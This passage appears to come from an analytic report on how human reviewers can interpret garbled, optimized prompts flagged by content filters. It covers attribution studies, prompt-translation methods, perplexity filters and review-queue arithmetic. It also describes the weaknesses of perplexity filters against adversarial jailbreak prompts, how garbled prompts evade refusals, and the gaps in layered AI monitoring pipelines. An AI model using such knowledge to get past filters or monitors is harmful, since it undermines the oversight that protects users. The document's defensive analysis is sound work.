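Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 people and six attribution methods. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice more. There were three tasks:

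- One classifier told huskies from wolves by looking at the background instead of the animal. After the last round of training, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps.
- Another sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. Three methods helped significantly, but the gains were smaller. Plain gradients had been among the least useful methods for the huskies and were among the most useful here.
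- The third confused two species of fox, and participants saw equal numbers of its correct and incorrect answers. None of the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues found that a standard deletion test of faithfulness didn't predict which methods helped people, which counts against the usual explanation for such failures, that the maps are unfaithful. They propose that heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which features of those parts mattered. A highlighted patch of snow is enough to reveal that the wolf classifier relies on snow, but when an ear is highlighted on both species of fox, people can't tell whether its shape, size or color made the difference.

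Tokens partly avoid this problem, because a highlighted token is a definite thing. But the highlight doesn't show which of the token's properties matter. In Pythia's prompt about the painting, "Anne" could be there because the model needs that name, any woman's name or any word in that position. The dark red highlight would look the same in all three cases, but the replacement test can distinguish them.

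The six methods behind the fox result produced maps that differed in appearance as well as faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of the explanations. Their 200 participants looked at wiggly lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. There was no real AI. The researchers had hidden a peak (A) or a valley (B) in each line, surrounded it with random peaks and valleys of similar size, and highlighted it. For some groups, they slid the highlight sideways so that only part of it covered the hidden peak or valley.

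| Overlap between the highlight and the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so highlights that covered 70% of the right place were almost worthless, and covering less hardly reduced accuracy further. The results were too uncertain to show whether 100% coverage was better than 85%. The averages also don't show how much people differed. With perfect highlights, some people predicted very well and others stayed near chance, but at 70% coverage and below, nobody got more than three-quarters right.

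Although participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and the rule was as simple as "peak or valley", only about a quarter of those with perfect highlights could say what it was. Some participants predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so reviewers' sense of how well they understand a display is least informative when the display is wrong.

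Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put attributions into words with sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring part of a passage. They tested these explanations on another language model, GPT-5-mini, and not on people. GPT-5-mini was shown how one of three smaller models had answered a question about a passage, then predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

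| Explanation | Change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most important sentence | +10 to +17 |
| The most important token | −1 to +1 |
| The same attributions, rewritten more fluently by a model | about +2 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | +3 to +4 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +18 to +24 |

Naming the most important token did not help the judge, even though the judge could read the whole passage. This is discouraging for reviewers of ten-token prompts, which have no sentences to provide context. But this is a severe test of highlighted tokens, because the word that settled one question is unlikely to settle another.

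The success of step-by-step reasoning is also less impressive because most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's reasoning, it added 24 points for Llama's own answers and still added about 18 for the other models' answers. The judge was also a language model, which may use explanations differently from a person, so neither the good results nor the bad ones carry over directly to human reviewers.

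### How prior beliefs change which method looks best

People find it easier to predict a model that behaves as they expect, with or without an explanation. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this can distort comparisons between explanation methods. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, people are more likely to reject a valid argument if it concludes that no birds can fly than if it concludes that no cats can fly.

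They trained a deliberately strange model to remove that advantage. When asked a question about a passage, it answered with the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurred. They compared it with a normal model that usually answered correctly. They asked 123 people to predict the models' answers and showed them the real answer after each prediction. Some people saw highlights on the ten words that plain gradients or integrated gradients scored highest, and others saw no highlights.

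| | Normal model | Strange model |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Plain gradients did better on the strange model, but a researcher who tested only the normal model would have recommended integrated gradients. The better method also depended on the models when 48 other people used highlights to pick the better of two models. When they chose between the normal model and the strange one, both methods worked well (95% accuracy with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients). When they chose between the normal model and a weaker one that made more ordinary mistakes, accuracy was 85% with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is about chance.

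This is probably the most hopeful evidence for showing highlights to reviewers. People never worked out the strange rule without highlights and kept giving the sensible answer, but they predicted most of the strange model's behavior when highlights were shown. Like the husky result, this suggests that highlights are good at exposing a simple shortcut that a model uses repeatedly.

Optimized prompts rarely offer that kind of repetition. Each one comes from its own search, so what a reviewer learns about "Bee" in one prompt doesn't help with the next. Reviewers might learn a few regularities, such as the strong influence of the last token, but a written guideline could teach them that quickly. Any test of highlights on optimized prompts should at least include prompts whose driving tokens look irrelevant. If it used only prompts like the one with "Phoenix", much of the reviewers' success would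 come from their own expectations, and the test would overstate the benefit of highlights.

### Translating the prompt instead

BayesPrompt, the method from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, may help reviewers in a different way. A reviewer who can't interpret the garbled string ending in "driver" could instead read the question about racing drivers that BayesPrompt produced, since the model outputs "Sebastian Vettel" for both.

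The method's two terms, one for the output and one for readable text, come from Bayes' rule:

P(prompt | output) = P(output | prompt) × P(prompt) / P(output)

The output is fixed, so P(output) is the same for every candidate prompt. Prompts that score well on the two terms together would therefore be the most likely to have led to the output if prompts were drawn from ordinary text. BayesPrompt samples from these prompts, so it can give a reviewer several candidates instead of one.

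BayesPrompt translates the model's output back into a question, and its formula doesn't include the original garbled string. Suppose one flagged string gets the answer "Sebastian Vettel" because of the word "driver", and another gets it through fragments of "Ferrari" and "German". BayesPrompt would sample from the same set of readable prompts for both, so the translation can't contain any information about which tokens in a particular string are driving the model.

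A reviewer learns little from an answer like "42" or "yes" alone, but a few readable prompts that lead to the same answer might suggest why the model gave it. However, there may be many such prompts with nothing in common, and for short outputs the most natural ones could be very different from anything in the original string.

Comparing the full range of answers, as Melamed and colleagues did for the star-formation string, is a stricter test of equivalence than matching one output, but it doesn't solve the problem either. A translation can bias a reviewer in the same way as knowing the output, by making a few tokens look like the whole explanation. A reviewer who sees "What is the star formation process?" beside the garbled string will naturally pair "star" with "stars" and "formation" with "cation". But in the replacement test on prompts of this kind, almost all the tokens tried were needed,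 including those that match nothing in the question.

Harmful requests could be harder to translate. If a garbled prompt gets a model to write something it would normally refuse, the plain version of the request is a poor translation, because the model would refuse it and the harmful output would be improbable. The search would have to find a readable prompt that also avoids the refusal. There may not be one, and if there is, it might avoid the refusal in a completely different way from the garbled prompt.

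### Prompts that aren't text

Some learned prompts have no tokens to highlight. A continuous prompt, or soft prompt, is a list of vectors placed in front of the user's text. Developers train these vectors directly to adapt a model to a task without retraining the model. The vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, and a reviewer who opens the prompt sees only numbers.

An obvious way to read such a prompt is to replace each vector with the closest token. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, object that prompts which work well can turn into arbitrary or even contradictory text this way, and that it treats each vector separately. Their method, InSPEcT, has the model produce the description:

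1. Run the model on the continuous prompt and save the internal representations that it produces.
2. Insert these into a second run of the same model, with a text prompt that leads it to write a description.
3. Read what it writes.

The descriptions often matched the task the prompt was trained for, and they became more accurate as the prompt got better at the task. A more elaborate version also revealed biased features in some prompts, and these tended to accompany biased predictions.

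Unlike BayesPrompt, InSPEcT starts from the prompt itself, so two prompts with the same effect can get different descriptions. In principle, it could also be applied to garbled text prompts, since they produce internal representations too.

Even a correct description only covers what the prompt does. "Decide whether a review is positive or negative" could accurately describe a continuous prompt without showing which of its vectors matter, or whether the model will rely on the word "excellent" or on the length of the review. The description also comes from the model under examination, so it may match the task the prompt suggests but omit a quirk that affects the answers. The correlation with biased predictions is encouraging on this point, but a correlation across many prompts doesn't guarantee that the description of any one prompt is complete.

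A reviewer can check whether a translation works like the original by making the same edit to both. If changing "driver" to "singer" makes the model name a singer for both the readable question and the garbled string, both depend on that word in a similar way. If the garbled string still produces Sebastian Vettel, or produces nonsense, the translation was a misleading guide. Each check covers only one token. Most tokens in a garbled string have no counterpart in the translation, so the reviewer has to go back to testing those by deleting and replacing them in the original.

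## Reviewing flagged prompts at volume

A reviewer with one garbled prompt can spend an afternoon deleting and replacing its tokens. But a company whose chatbot answers millions of prompts a day may have thousands of suspicious ones to review in that time, so reviewers can spend a few minutes on each at most.

Usually, an automatic filter first flags a prompt by scoring it and sometimes the model's answer. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools, and says it also learns of violations from user reports. Some flagged items then go to a person. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, the reviewer decides whether the activity breaks the rules or suggests that the user may commit violence, whether it needs more detailed human review, and whether to dismiss it. If the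 offense is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately and looks for the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.

In an August 2025 statement quoted by the journalist Noor Al-Sibai, OpenAI had described the reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies" that handled conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

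### Perplexity as a sign of unreadable text

Filters can look for unreadable prompts by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) bases it on the average negative log-probability of the tokens. For a text of N tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

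If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their average negative log probability is 0.34 and the perplexity is about 1.4. A model that gave every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word makes some of the next ones likely, whereas the neighboring tokens of an optimized prompt rarely occur together.

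The simplest filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Another version scores each short stretch of text, or window, separately, because a few strange tokens barely change the average of a long document. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both, with windows of ten tokens. The researchers set the thresholds at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests written in plain English. Both filters caught all the optimized prompts in the test. They also let every plain harmful request through, because none could exceed a threshold set that way.

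The same filters flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) cites a similar finding by Alon and Kamfonas that relying on perplexity alone can produce many false positives. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks hidden in material such as emails, notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity, and that there may be no single threshold that suits every topic.

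A server log shows why. Suppose a line has 20 predictable tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a session number made of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The line's perplexity is 2 without the session number and about 21 with it. A ten-token window inside the session number has a perplexity of 1,000. The number is unpredictable because it is meant to be different every time, and the filter's score can't distinguish it from a string that a search program produced.

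The Gemini researchers set their threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms on harmless emails. This lets a company limit how much its reviewers have to read, but it then has to accept whatever share of harmful prompts the filter catches at that threshold.

### A day's queue in numbers

Imagine a service that receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 100 are both harmful and unreadable. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. This is a hundred times better than the one-in-ten rate from 2023, which would produce about a million false alarms a day. The queue contains

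90 + 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,090 prompts

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flagged prompt needs about 505 hours to read the queue, or 63 eight-hour shifts without a break. Fewer than 1% of these prompts are harmful.

Suppose the reviewers confirm 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. They pass on 72 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, so the share of harmful prompts among those they pass on is

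72 / (72 + 1,000) = 6.7%

Whoever handles the next step still faces about 14 false alarms for every real case. The filter missed 10 of the day's 100 harmful prompts, and the reviewers dismissed another 18.

The table changes one part of this process at a time. In the row with two readers, the second reads only what the first confirmed and makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Change | Hours of reading | Harmful prompts passed on | Harmless prompts passed on | Share harmful |
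|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 505 | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Reviewers confirm 95% of true flags | 505 | 86 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Reviewers confirm 1% of false flags | 505 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Two readers must agree | 558 | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.01% of prompts | 55 | 72 | 100 | 42% |

Getting better at dismissing harmless prompts changes the share a great deal, but getting better at recognizing harmful ones hardly changes it, because there are so few of them. Dismissing harmless prompts may also be the most useful skill to teach, since a reviewer can learn to recognize server logs without knowing anything about how models respond to garbled text. But a tenfold improvement in the filter has the same effect on the share and saves 450 hours of reading a day.

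A second reader adds only 54 hours of work, but the figures in the table hold only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. In Levy and colleagues' experiment on reasoning texts, people often agreed on the same wrong sentence. If both reviewers are suspicious of the same harmless code, the second will remove far fewer false alarms than the table shows.

The three-minute figure is also an average over prompts that need very different amounts of time. One customer's software might send the same kind of log thousands of times, and a reviewer who could dismiss those flags as a group would have more time for the other prompts.

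### Rare targets and automatic labels

People tend to miss things they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In the imaginary queue, almost exactly 1% of the prompts are harmful. Reading a prompt is a different task from searching a picture, but if reviewers missed 30% of the harmful prompts, they would pass on 63 a day instead of 72. As they got used to answering no, they might also pass on fewer harmless prompts, so a larger share of what they passed on could be harmful even as they missed more.

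Anthropic described something similar among its own staff in its February 2026 risk report. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally needs the user's approval to run a command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic judged these checks to be weak, and thought this was likely because users become less careful when the overwhelming majority of checks find nothing malicious.

Automation bias, which *Automation bias in the AI Act* defines as the human tendency to rely too much on AI outputs, can push reviewers in the opposite direction. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time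 with a correct suggestion and 46% with a wrong one.

A prompt reviewer may feel pressure from both the filter's label and a long run of false alarms. Nobody seems to have measured which pressure is stronger for unreadable prompts. A supervisor could test this on a particular team by mixing prompts with known answers into the queue and counting how many harmful ones the reviewers confirm, with and without the filter's label.

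### What fraud analysts gained from explanations

The closest evidence from real review work comes from online shopping. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), studied three professional analysts who check orders for a large retailer. A model scores each order from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The retailer's system normally approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and the analysts review those in between. They can approve an order, decline it or send it to a senior analyst.

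The experiment used past orders with known outcomes, about 15% of them fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. There were seven conditions with 500 orders each. In the first, analysts saw only the order details and the customer's history. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the other five, they saw the score and six highlighted details, in green if they supposedly made fraud less likely and red if more likely. Three of these five conditions used real attribution methods, including LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. Another highlighted details at random, and the last highlighted irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

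Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the fraud it attracts later. They put the loss from declining a legitimate $100 order at $80, because the customer may give up on the purchase or on the shop. They assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly but take ten minutes.

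| What analysts saw | Seconds per order | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Sent to a senior analyst | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Model's score | 51.3 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
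| Score and random details | 56.3 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts about 28 seconds faster per order, and roughly 22 of those seconds came from sending fewer orders to a senior analyst. The score had no clear effect on the money lost. The explanations didn't improve decisions either, and two of the three real methods slowed the analysts significantly, by 14 to 16 seconds. The analysts seemed to catch fewer frauds with explanations, but each condition had only about 75 frauds and the difference wasn't significant.

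Their confidence followed a different pattern. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the order details alone and 24% with the score. With the real explanations, the figure was over ten percentage points higher still. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant details, so they apparently noticed something was wrong, but they didn't send more orders to a senior analyst.

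In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, accuracy was significantly higher with explanations. In that study half of the orders were fraudulent, analysts couldn't send orders to a senior colleague, and every mistake counted equally. Accuracy is a poor measure when most cases are harmless. In the newer experiment, approving every order would have been right about 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts were right in any of the seven conditions.

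The study has limits, some of which could have hidden a benefit. The analysts went through the conditions in sequence, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison, and they received no feedback to help them learn to use the explanations. They were also reading order details, which they understand, rather than garbled text. But they were professionals, 15% of the cases in their queue were fraudulent, and they caught about half of those. If prompt reviewers performed like the analysts who saw the model's score, they would pass on 44 harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless ones, so 3.6% of the prompts they passed on would be harmful. The 80% and 10% in the example may therefore be generous.

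In interviews, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted details compared with past decisions. A second experiment, on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers, suggests that help tailored to the task can work. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that highlights from general-purpose methods made people more confident but led to worse decisions, while highlighting similar passages in the two documents improved decisions. Prompt review tools might similarly show earlier flagged prompts that resemble the new one, and what they turned out to be. This would help a reviewer recognize a familiar log format without having to explain the model.

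### When a reviewer needs to know the driving tokens

Reviewers can make most decisions about a flagged prompt without knowing which tokens cause the output. To block a prompt, a reviewer only needs to know that the model gives a harmful answer to it, such as instructions for malware, and one run can show that. To ban an account or escalate a case, the reviewer also needs the rest of the conversation and the user's history.

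Explaining an incident requires knowing which words affected the model. If a company tells a customer or a regulator that certain words made the model misbehave, the statement is wrong unless changing those words changes the behavior. An engineer who repairs a filter by adding a rule about particular tokens also needs to know that those tokens matter. A rule based on tokens that merely look suspicious will flag more harmless text and may miss the next harmful prompt.

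Correctly identified tokens can still make a bad filter rule, though. In the story model's jumbled prompt, the most influential token was the final full stop, and a filter can't flag every text that ends in one. The engineer may do better to add the whole prompt, with its correct label, to the filter's training examples, which doesn't require anyone to find the driving tokens.

When someone needs to know which tokens are driving the model, rerunning it is usually cheaper than asking a person. The table compares the cost of a reviewer's three-minute guess with the cost of running the original prompt once and then once more with each token deleted. The figures are based on a reviewer costing $30 an hour and a run costing a fifth of a cent.

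| Method | Ten-token prompt | 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Three-minute human guess | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| One run for each version | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Ten runs for each version, to allow for random variation | $0.22 | $2.02 |

At these prices, a reviewer's guess costs as much as 750 runs. For a very long prompt, a reviewer could cost less than the runs, but would also find the prompt harder to read. The guess is also unreliable, since even the researchers who marked Pythia's prompts while looking at the outputs probably missed many tokens that mattered. Deleting one token at a time can also mislead when another token has the same effect, but a tester can check for this with further runs.

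Deleting one token at a time from all 10,090 flagged prompts would take about 111,000 runs if each prompt had ten tokens, or roughly 1% of the service's daily traffic. With 100 tokens each, it would take about a million runs, or 10%. Server logs that a reviewer can dismiss at a glance don't need this, so it makes sense to save the reruns for confirmed cases that need an explanation.

### How much staff at the laboratories read

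Automated systems do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that look for particular kinds of violation during conversations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending three minutes reading each account's conversations would take more than 3,000 hours a day, so people presumably didn't read the conversations behind most of these bans. Some bans wouldn't have required any reading, since the total includes accounts banned for using Claude from unsupported regions.

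Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed, so a later review changes a substantial number of decisions. The 11% isn't the error rate for all bans, because people who think they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, and some wrongly banned users never do.

The most detailed figures are for Claude Code's use inside Anthropic, not for customers' prompts. In February 2026, a model checked samples of the agent's work and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a third summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 original flags. By August the number was about 50 a week, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

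In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle misbehavior and nearly all of the examples in several smaller sets. But Anthropic hadn't evaluated the second model, which removes false alarms. If it discards a real problem, the researcher will probably never see it. So a team that wants to know whether its human review works also has to test the automatic steps that come before it.

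The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, for eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude, so none reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model search the 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

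The staff could manage the reading because the model had narrowed millions of exchanges to a few dozen. Neither set seems to have come from exchanges the model had classified as harmless, so the staff could check whether flagged exchanges were harmful but couldn't find harmful ones the model had missed.

In another search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 230 people a year. Anthropic instead used its own models, along with tools for examining their internal workings.

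Anthropic has also lowered the priority of a plan to search past conversations for signs that people were getting around its protections against chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it wrote that it hadn't found this "actionable enough to prioritize". It continued to rely on filters that block answers as the model writes them and on payments to outsiders who report weaknesses.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

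The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. That doesn't normally include an ordinary chatbot or the review of prompts its filter has flagged. The rule could matter when a company builds a language model into a high-risk system and relies on people to notice when an input makes the model misbehave.

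The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect unexpected behavior
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available tools
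- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. As with the second reader in the queue, a second confirmation helps most when the two people don't make the same mistakes.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the law's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

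Article 14 has no general requirement to identify driving tokens, though the duty to interpret outputs correctly might require it in a few cases. For an unreadable input, an overseer could usually meet the other duties by recognizing that something is wrong and stopping the system. It is harder to say what would count as effective oversight. A company can easily show that it told its staff about automation bias, but warnings did little against hindsight bias, and there is no strong reason to expect them to work better here. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. A reviewer with three minutes per prompt and a queue that is 99% false alarms may understand automation bias and still not have time to resist it.

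### The case for keeping people in the process

Human reviewers can use context that a filter lacks. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The same garbled string could come from a researcher testing a model, a student who pasted the wrong file or someone trying to cause harm. Reviewers can't distinguish these cases by analyzing the tokens, but they might be able to from the surrounding conversation.

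Reviewers may also notice a new kind of misuse before anyone has trained a filter to find it. In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI says that it can't predict every abusive use of its technology and has human investigators look for particular kinds of harm on particular services. This is a better use of people than reading random traffic. In the imaginary service, the filter misses 10 harmful prompts among almost 10 million unflagged ones. Reading 1,000 of those at random every day would take 50 hours of reviewer time a day and find a harmful prompt about once in three years. An investigator who starts from a user's complaint or a suspicious account is far more likely to find one.

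Language models can now judge context and spot patterns too, at much lower cost, and they already do most of this work at Anthropic. The argument that only people can do it will probably get weaker. A stronger reason to keep human reviewers is that models from the same company may share blind spots. When one version of Claude flags conversations and another discards the false alarms, a mistake that both make will go unnoticed unless someone outside that chain checks a sample.

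Human reviewers can provide accountability even if they are no better than the filter at judging prompts. A ban can cut someone off from their work, and a report to the police can do much more harm. The person affected needs somebody who can reconsider the decision, give reasons for it and take responsibility if it was wrong. Reviewers need the time and authority to disagree with the filter, or they are only there to take the blame. They should also record whether anyone reran the model to check their explanation of a prompt, so that a colleague handling the appeal doesn't mistake a guess about which tokens drove the model for a test result.
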